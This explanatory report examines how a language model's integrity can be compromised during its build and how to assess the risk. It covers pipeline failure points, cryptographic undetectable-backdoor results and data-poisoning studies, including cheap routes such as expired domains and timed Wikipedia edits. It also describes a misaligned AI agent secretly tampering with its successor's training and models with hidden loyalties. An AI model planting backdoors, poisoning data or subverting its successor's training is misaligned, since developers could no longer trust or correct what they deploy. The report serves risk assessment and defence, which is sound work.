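# How a trained model's integrity can be compromised while it is built, and how to account for this in risk assessment

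## How a model is built and what it means to compromise it

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. To set the weights, a developer collects text and trains the program on it for weeks, using hundreds or thousands of processors. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the weights slightly so that the program predicts the text better. Later rounds of training turn the program into one that answers questions or writes code. The build pipeline is the whole process, from collecting the data to storing and releasing the weights, together with the code and machines that carry it out. A model has integrity when it is what its developer meant to build, with no secret or unauthorised changes to the model or its inputs.

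The term comes from computer security, where integrity is one of three aims, alongside confidentiality and availability. For a model, confidentiality means that the weights and training data stay secret, and availability means that the service runs when people need it. An attack can breach one aim without breaching the others. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the model's integrity intact, while someone who slips text into the training data may compromise integrity without ever seeing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity has received the least attention of the three. Outages cost a company revenue immediately, and the research organisation RAND has already produced a detailed threat model for weight theft, but they found no equivalent for tampering.

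### One model, from web page to file

Most developers publish little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models stage by stage, and the institute released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models. The larger size has 32 billion weights. Closed developers will differ in the details, but the order of the stages is not unique to Olmo. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a newer open model trained on AMD hardware, lists the same stages.

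The build starts with text that other people have published, mostly as web pages. Ettinger and colleagues took 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive. Web pages make up 76% of the text in the main training mix, academic PDFs fetched by the institute's own crawler 14%, and public code from GitHub 7%. The rest is mathematics pages, papers and encyclopaedias. Anyone who can publish a page, a PDF or a code repository can therefore add to the pipeline's first input. Some of the data also passed through suppliers, since another project had already extracted the text from some of the web pages and the code came from a ready-made collection. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, notes that some datasets hold only links, and the content behind a link can change after someone has compiled the list.

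Most of the collected text never reaches the model. Simple rules on length, symbols, repetition and language cut the number of web documents by 84.6%, and removing duplicates brought it down to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each remaining document for quality. The score determines both whether a document is included and how often it appears. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. An outsider who learned what the classifier scores highly would have a way to get text repeated as well as admitted. The filtering stage also relies on outside data and models. The classifier's examples of good text came from four public datasets, one of them a collection of real chatbot conversations, and two of Google's Gemma models screened the PDFs for personal information.

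It also runs on ordinary software. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that a compromised Python package could silently alter training data, as could anyone with write access to the data store. The coalition also wants developers to protect the mixing proportions, the settings that fix how much text comes from each source, because changing them can skew a model without altering any document.

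Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. The 32-billion-weight model read 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) over about 45 days, first on 512 processors and then on 1,024. The inputs are the prepared data files, the training code, its libraries and settings, and the latest checkpoint whenever the run restarts after a crash. Outsiders cannot write to any of these directly, but fairly modest inside access can be enough to change what the model learns from. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran one training stage of an earlier Olmo model, for harmless purposes, with some of the data swapped. The list of data paths was edited to point to the substitute files, and the unmodified loading code read them. A person who can edit that list can therefore swap training data without having access to the dataset or changing the training code.

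Two shorter stages follow on selected material. The first strengthens skills such as mathematics and coding, and the second lets the model handle long documents. More than half the text in the first of these stages is synthetic, including reasoning generated by models from Google, Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba. For the 32-billion-weight model, the team ran it twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. Averaging takes little time or computing power, and it is another step at which a substituted file would affect the resulting model.

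Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight reasoning model on about 2.25 million examples, each a prompt with an answer to imitate. They then trained it on 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so that it learned to prefer the better one. Other companies' models also generated much of this data. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated reasoning and answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied test cases for code, and two Qwen models of very different size produced the better and worse answers. One of the team's filters removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Presumably some examples did, which is a small sign that a supplier's model can pass on its leanings as well as its skills.

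Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker usually needs inside access to reach post-training data, because most of it is private. They note exceptions, such as users who manipulate the thumbs-up ratings a company trains on. Olmo 3 is another partial exception, since many of its chat prompts come from public collections of conversations. But for the reasoning model's fine-tuning set, the team had DeepSeek R1 generate new answers to those prompts, so an outsider could supply only the prompts.

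In reinforcement learning, the last training stage, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. A scoring program rates these answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests on Amazon's cloud service, and for open-ended chat, another model, Qwen3 32B, scores the answer between 0 and 1. Anyone who can edit the scoring program or the judging model's instructions can change what the finished model learns without altering any training text.

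Evaluation happens throughout the build. The team used benchmark scores to choose data mixes, learning rates and checkpoints, and also tested the candidates with a set of informal questions. Evaluation code therefore affects which weights are kept, and someone who tampered with it could influence that choice or hide a fault.

The last step is packaging. The training software includes a tool that converts a checkpoint into the format of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Many users then shrink the file by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites academic work in which this rounding triggers the harmful behaviour, so testing the full-size model would not reveal it. Between stages, the weights are kept in storage and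 often pass from one team to another. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how loose permissions on that storage would let an insider alter the weights and so affect every product built on them.

Olmo 3 was trained from scratch. Many developers instead download a base model that someone else has already trained and adapt it. For these developers, the entire sequence above is a single input from a supplier.

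### Who can reach each step

The table lists the failure points, which are the places where a change to an input, a tool or a file can alter the finished model, and shows which of four kinds of access provide a route to each. The entries are inferences from the inputs and tools described above, and they do not estimate how likely a route is to work.

| Failure point | Outsider who publishes on the web | Supplier | Employee | AI agent that writes training code |
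|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages, PDFs, public code | Yes | Yes, through ready-made datasets | Yes, in the data store | Through collection scripts |
| Filters, classifiers, mixing proportions | Only by writing text that passes | Through libraries and screening models | Yes | Yes, in filter code |
| Training code, settings, data paths | No | Through libraries and cloud machines | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints and merging | No | Through a base model or merging tool | Yes, with storage access | Only if its account can write there |
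| Fine-tuning and preference examples | Partly, through public prompts and user ratings | Yes, where outside models write the answers | Yes | Through generation scripts |
| Reward programs and judging models | No | Through test cases and the judging model | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation data and code | Partly, by publishing test answers | Through benchmarks and libraries | Yes | Yes |
| Conversion and quantisation | No | Through conversion tools and services | Yes | Yes, in conversion scripts |
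| Stored and released files | No | Through the hosting site | Yes, with storage access | Only if its account can write there |

"Yes" in the employee column means that at least one employee has the access, though the number varies widely between organisations. Every row has an entry in the supplier column, which readers can easily overlook if they think of the supply chain as only downloaded datasets.

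The last column is the newest. Banerjee and Aarne treat a misaligned agent, an AI system with goals its developers did not intend, as an attacker. Companies already use models to write code and aim to automate AI research, so such a model could tamper with the training of its successor. Even an agent with no goals of its own is a risk, because an outsider who can plant instructions in something the agent reads can use its write access.

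### Sabotage, subversion and accident

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their aim. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve someone else's ends. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers measure performance all the time. That is true of large losses, but small ones can be mistaken for random variation. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests on 14 models, scores on one science benchmark varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a one-point loss there would look like chance.

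Subversion takes three forms, which differ mainly in when the behaviour shows. A broad bias, such as a slant towards one government's positions, affects answers everywhere, so an evaluator who asks enough political questions will find it, though agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a feature of the surroundings, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code. Without it the model behaves normally, including during tests. A hidden loyalty needs no trigger, because the model consistently pursues its attacker's interests and works out for itself when to act and when to keep quiet. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat. When they wrote, they judged that models lacked the awareness and independence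 to scheme for an attacker, but expected that this might soon change. They also note that the same method of attack may produce a backdoor in a less capable model and a hidden loyalty in a more capable one. If so, an old weakness in a pipeline becomes more dangerous as models improve, even if the attacker does nothing more.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This can create a backdoor, but it can also sabotage the model without creating one. Backdoors can have other causes too, such as altered training code or a swapped checkpoint.

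The word "secret" in the definition of integrity covers cases where a company's own leaders compromise its model. Banerjee and Aarne discuss executives who might have their company's model trained to serve them personally. A chief executive's order is arguably authorised, but a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive has still lost its integrity.

Many of the problems that arise in a build are accidental. Ettinger and colleagues discovered that GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics, had leaked in full into their training data. The leak could have inflated the model's score, but the model did slightly better without the leaked material, apparently because the material's format did not match the test's. Like an attack, accidental corruption leaves a developer with something other than the intended model, and the same records and checks may catch it. Passing many tests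 is fair evidence that no consequential accident occurred, because accidents happen without regard to the tests, but it is much weaker evidence against an attack, because an attacker may have designed the change to pass them.

### Why inspection is hard

People write ordinary software as instructions, so a malicious addition sits on particular lines that a colleague or a scanning tool can find. A model's behaviour is not written out this way. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, what a model knows is spread across its weighted connections, and no single place in the file holds a given fact or habit. An inspector who has all 32 billion weights can run the model on chosen inputs and see what it does, but cannot tell from the weights what it would do on other inputs.

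Software has a second line of defence that models mostly lack. With some care, an engineer can compile the same source code twice and get identical files, so a mismatch between a released program and a fresh build is a warning. Training rarely allows this check. Computers round when they add fractions, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports that retraining from the same public text with the same recorded settings did not produce bit-identical results on different devices. Those were small models, each trained on one processor in under a day. For large runs, the case that exact reproduction is impractical rests more on how the runs work, but it is strong. Olmo 3's main run stopped and restarted after crashes. In its reinforcement learning, many machines generate answers at different speeds,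 and the weights depend on which answers arrive first. When the team repeated the reinforcement learning of its smaller model on newer infrastructure, it reported "similar performance", which is a looser standard than an identical file.

Cost is another obstacle to checking a model by training it again. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates, and repeating all of it would cost about the same. The resulting file would also differ from the original almost everywhere, and there is no simple way to tell a harmless difference from a planted one.

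The remaining evidence is the history of the build. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) documents a model with 120 billion weights and distinguishes the released code, which others can run to train a similar model, from the internal logs and saved checkpoints, which establish how the released weights were produced. The developer keeps those logs and checkpoints. The Allen Institute describes even its published training mixes as reconstructions of what the model was trained on. Hashes and signatures can show that a file has not changed since someone recorded it, but not that it was sound at the time.

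An assessor who cannot tell by inspection whether a model has been compromised has to reason about risk, which involves four main terms. Likelihood is the chance that someone exploits a failure point, or that it goes wrong by accident, within a stated period. Consequence is the harm that would follow. A safeguard is any measure that lowers either, and residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place. For example, when a developer fine-tunes a model on answers generated by an outside model, the likelihood of tampering depends on who controls the outside model and who can edit its answers before training. The consequence depends on what the finished model will do, and is far greater for an agent that writes a bank's software than for a homework helper. A filter that discards odd answers is a safeguard, and the residual risk comes from poisoned answers that look ordinary. Signing the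 final weights would not reduce that risk, because training on the poisoned answers would already have altered the weights.

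## What theory says about finding a hidden change

Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so an assessor will usually start by testing it. Probability theory limits how much an assessor can conclude from tests that find nothing wrong, and results from cryptography show that some hidden changes would escape much more sophisticated searches.

### What passing tests can establish

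Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and an evaluator draws n test inputs independently from the same source. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

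With 10,000 tests and no failures, the bound is 0.0003, or about one input in 3,300. That is useful evidence against ordinary faults, though a service that answers a million similar requests a day could still get 300 wrong. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, so an evaluator who rewords 100 questions 100 times each has far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests would provide.

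The bound covers only inputs that come from the same source as the tests. If a backdoored model fails whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise, its p is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a date next year, that share is zero, and the model will pass any number of tests this year. The bound of 0.03% is still correct, but it is irrelevant to the attack, because the attacker chooses inputs that contain the trigger, and the model fails on all of them.

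A trigger that is merely rare is almost as hard to find by random testing. If one test input in a billion contains it, 10,000 tests have about one chance in 100,000 of including it. A clean model would pass all the tests and a backdoored one would pass them with probability 99.999%, so passing barely changes the odds that a model is backdoored. By the same formula, the evaluator would need three billion tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

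### The untrusted trainer

An evaluator could search for triggers instead of waiting for one to turn up. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether any search could be good enough. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds the promised accuracy. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

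In their formal definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the model and produces the key, and the other uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the definition does not cover an auditor with unlimited computing power. The definition implies that the backdoored model is as accurate as an honestly trained one, since an auditor can measure accuracy. Triggered inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, and the 3/n bound is no help with inputs that rare.

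The definition has two main versions. In the weaker, black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the stronger, white-box version, the auditor also has every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies.

An attacker can use digital signatures to backdoor any model in a way that a black-box auditor cannot detect. A signature scheme has a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them, and nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the model's answer with the one the attacker wants; otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. The original and backdoored models differ only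 on validly signed inputs, so an auditor who found a difference would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The signature check is still in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to find by inspection. An auditor who found it would know that the model had a backdoor but could not produce an input that triggered it. Further training may not remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers and ordinary further training does not change its weights. A customer would presumably notice if fine-tuning had no effect, but an attacker might protect only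 the part that checks signatures.

Hiding a backdoor from a white-box auditor is much harder, and the 2022 proofs cover only small, special networks. One proof covers networks trained with a method called random Fourier features. The training software fills the network's single hidden layer with random numbers, keeps them fixed, and learns only how to combine the layer's outputs. The attacker follows this method on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like ordinary random draws but share a hidden pattern, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every output of the hidden layer, which reverses the decision. An auditor who could spot the pattern could also solve lattice problems that underpin encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version,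 because anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to get the key.

An auditor could confirm that the company ran the agreed code on the agreed data, and the customer could still receive a backdoored model, because the company could have manipulated the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly. The source of randomness therefore belongs on the list of failure points, alongside the training settings.

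### Which models the proofs cover

Later work has extended the white-box results, with conditions. The 2022 proofs compare a model's weights with a known random distribution, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that no formula exists for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only where honest developers also obfuscate their networks, scrambling them so that nobody can tell how they work.

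*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes the known obfuscation methods as far from practical. Its own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. Someone with the backdoor key can take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as nearly identical, which could, for example, get a forbidden item past a filter. With enough compression, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether a model is backdoored or honestly trained. The auditor could find such pairs of inputs by brute force, but honestly trained models contain them too.

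| Result | What the auditor sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Outputs only | Any model | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered random numbers, cosine units (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Weights and training data | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Lattice problems are hard |
| Tampered random numbers, ReLU units (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Weights and training data | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Finding a planted sparse pattern in noise is hard |
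| Obfuscated networks (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*) | Weights | Networks and language models that pass through an obfuscation step | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Deep networks (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Weights | Feedforward networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptography for keeping others from using it |

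None of these white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, such as Olmo 3. The gap may be narrowing, since Bogdanov and colleagues cite two further constructions from 2026 for pre-trained image classifiers. They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 results, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. An outsider without the key to the Fourier-features backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives its owner less of an advantage than it first seemed to.

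### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a hidden change is impossible to detect, a defender might still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps goes wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions is almost certainly right. The user never has the program compute x + y directly, so a wrong answer planted there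 would do no damage.

The 2024 paper applies this idea to models. When the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, the defender picks random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, queries the model there and extrapolates. An attacker can corrupt the model's answer at a chosen input, but corrupting its answers at most random points would make it fail an ordinary accuracy test. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, whereas the number of examples needed to train a new linear model does. However, the basic method also magnifies the model's ordinary errors in proportion to the number of variables.

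The guarantee is proved only for tasks with uniformly distributed inputs and a true answer close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a similarly simple structure. For tasks with no structure, the same paper shows that cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Chat and coding are far from the cases the proofs cover, because prompts are not uniformly distributed and no simple function is known to give the right answer.

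*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a compatible result in a different setting, where the attacker chooses the function but not the trigger input. When computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning the function from scratch, but it becomes impossible once the class of possible functions is rich enough to support obfuscation.

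A simpler defence from the 2022 paper averages the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input. This can mask a small trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger one.

### When the tools are compromised

Inspecting the build instead of the model can also fail. The classic argument for this is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), which uses the example of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and inserted a secret way in. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see the alteration, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source, and every compiler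 built from that clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and that reading the source is no protection. The argument applies to any program that handles other programs, down to the microcode inside a processor. AI training relies on compilers and libraries, so it has the same problem. Developers also use models to generate training answers and write training code, and a compromised model in either role could pass a hidden change on to its successor while the code that people review looks clean.

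*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test that can expose a hidden self-copying alteration in a compiler. Suppose a supplier provides a compiler and its source code, and claims that the compiler built itself from that source. An engineer compiles the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source specifies, although its file will differ from the supplier's because the two compilers generate different instructions. The engineer then uses this result to compile the same source again. If the supplier's claim is true, the new file and the supplier's file both come from compilers that follow the same source, so they should match bit for bit. A hidden self-copying alteration would break the match unless the attacker had compromised both compilers in the same way, so the second compiler need not be trustworthy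 in general.

This works because compilation can be made exactly repeatable. Large training runs generally can't be, so a mismatch between the two models wouldn't be evidence of tampering. The engineer could compare how the models behave instead, but that has the same limits as testing. Wheeler's method still works for the parts of the pipeline that do repeat exactly, such as compiling the training software, and the engineer can check many data filters and file conversions by rerunning them on independent machines.

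Even if training could be repeated exactly, a matching result would not rule out a hidden change. A match shows that the output corresponds to the source, but someone still has to read the source. That is feasible for a compiler, but a model's source includes billions of documents, and a faithful second run would learn from a poisoned document just as the first did. The Fourier-features attack is harder still to catch this way, because a second run that reuses the attacker's random numbers reproduces the backdoor exactly, while one with fresh numbers removes it but no longer matches.

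### From worst cases to likely attacks

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. An assessor should accept at least the black-box part of this conclusion, which is that no set of queries, however large or well chosen, can certify that such a model is clean. The proofs provide no estimate of how often anyone attempts these attacks, and an attacker whose simple trigger already escapes the usual tests has little reason to build cryptography into a network.

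The proofs also assume an attacker who controls the weights, the random numbers or the whole training process. A base-model supplier and some employees have that control, but someone who can only publish web pages does not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference matters. If a trigger rule enters a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training process. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, success at installing and reconstructing a simple secret rule rose together, but both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard rule.

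The defender in Kaneko's result, however, already has examples of triggered inputs, which an assessor with no prior suspicion lacks. The result is also about working out the trigger rule, not about detecting a backdoor. A crude backdoor can therefore survive testing without any cryptography, and only detection trials can show how often it does. Better-chosen tests might catch a backdoor that came from poisoned data, because the main obstacle is that the trigger is rare. But if the supplier could have altered the weights directly, a black-box test that finds nothing should lower an assessor's estimate of deliberate tampering very little, however many queries it includes.

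## Experiments with compromised training data

A crude backdoor can survive testing, so attackers who can only publish text could be dangerous. The danger depends on how much poisoned text they need, whether they can get it into a dataset, whether a filter stops it and whether later training undoes its effect. Researchers have tested each of these separately, mostly with harmless behaviours. None of the experiments below follows poisoned text from a public web page to a released model.

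### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million tokens of poison for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, and more for larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of training data.

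The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

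The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only once the model has learned to refuse them. They compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

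The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although this share was some 20 times smaller for the largest model, that model was not harder to poison. The backdoor appeared in models of all sizes after they had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

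A second set of experiments more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

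The German backdoor was also hard to notice. One poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but further training on clean text soon made it respond almost exclusively to the real trigger. A tester trying similar phrases would therefore be less likely to find the backdoor after clean training.

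Fine-tuning produced similar results. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. The team also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

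"Near-constant" is a fair description of these results. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples required, though they warn that other equations would fit as well. Other settings matter more than dataset size. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, shifted the number required from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one behaviour and one training recipe.

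The experiments were also smaller and less realistic than current practice. The largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 20 tokens per weight, while the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on about 170. Producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as an agent misbehaving only in certain settings, would take more documents. They put the poison directly into the training data, so it did not have to get past a crawler or a filter, and they did not give the models they trained from scratch realistic post-training. An assessor can conclude that a huge dataset does not protect a model by diluting the poison, but not that 250 documents would compromise a commercial model.

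### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the 250-document experiment, the same number of documents worked about equally well on small and large models. This does not show that larger models are more vulnerable, although Banerjee and Aarne cite it as evidence that vulnerability grows with size.

The main evidence for the stronger claim comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were harmful. There were three kinds of harmful data. The first contained answers to dangerous requests. The second contained slanted political commentary, to represent a company that had chosen its news articles carelessly. The third taught the model a backdoor, so that it wrote safe code if the prompt gave one year and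 vulnerable code if the prompt gave the following year.

Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and political slant (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129), the only behaviour with a trigger. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger versions seemed harder to poison. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend was also significant after most passes, but this result deserves less weight because it depends on leaving out the exception.

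Earlier evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning was also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of the paper's experiments, which aimed to make models generally worse at their tasks.

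The two newer studies address different questions. Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together, and their results cannot show which of the two matters. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and dataset size together. They suggest that the findings might be reconciled if larger models learn more from each poisoned example while the extra clean data slightly weakens the effect. In that case, a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset would be especially easy to poison, although neither study tested this directly.

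Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset draws on more sources and so gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents. This argument would hold even if large and small models were equally vulnerable.

### Getting text into a dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two cheap ways to do it.

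The first affects datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, usually of images, with a caption for each. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from their original sites. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Collecting the data for COYO-700M had taken nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which together cost less than $1,000.

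The team bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

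The second route was through Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular one, usually to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits, and they expected account bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Souly and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that poisoned their largest model, so a small fraction of those edits might still be enough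 to poison a model.

Carlini and colleagues report that the maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The team also added an option to the most popular download tool to reject images whose hash does not match. This check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the original files. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until editors had had time to correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

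Hashes help only when someone has a trusted original to compare the data with, and Carlini and colleagues note that none exists for the web archive Common Crawl. Developers have to rely on filters for this kind of text.

### How much a filter helps

Banerjee and Aarne argue that even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would let through enough to compromise a model. They start from 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. Because the filter lets through one poisoned document in 1,000, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. A model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, would use 100 trillion tokens of training data. The planted text would equal only 0.00029% of that.

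In general, an attacker must plant 250 ÷ (1 − c) documents, where c is the share of poisoned documents the filter catches. The table applies this formula to several cases.

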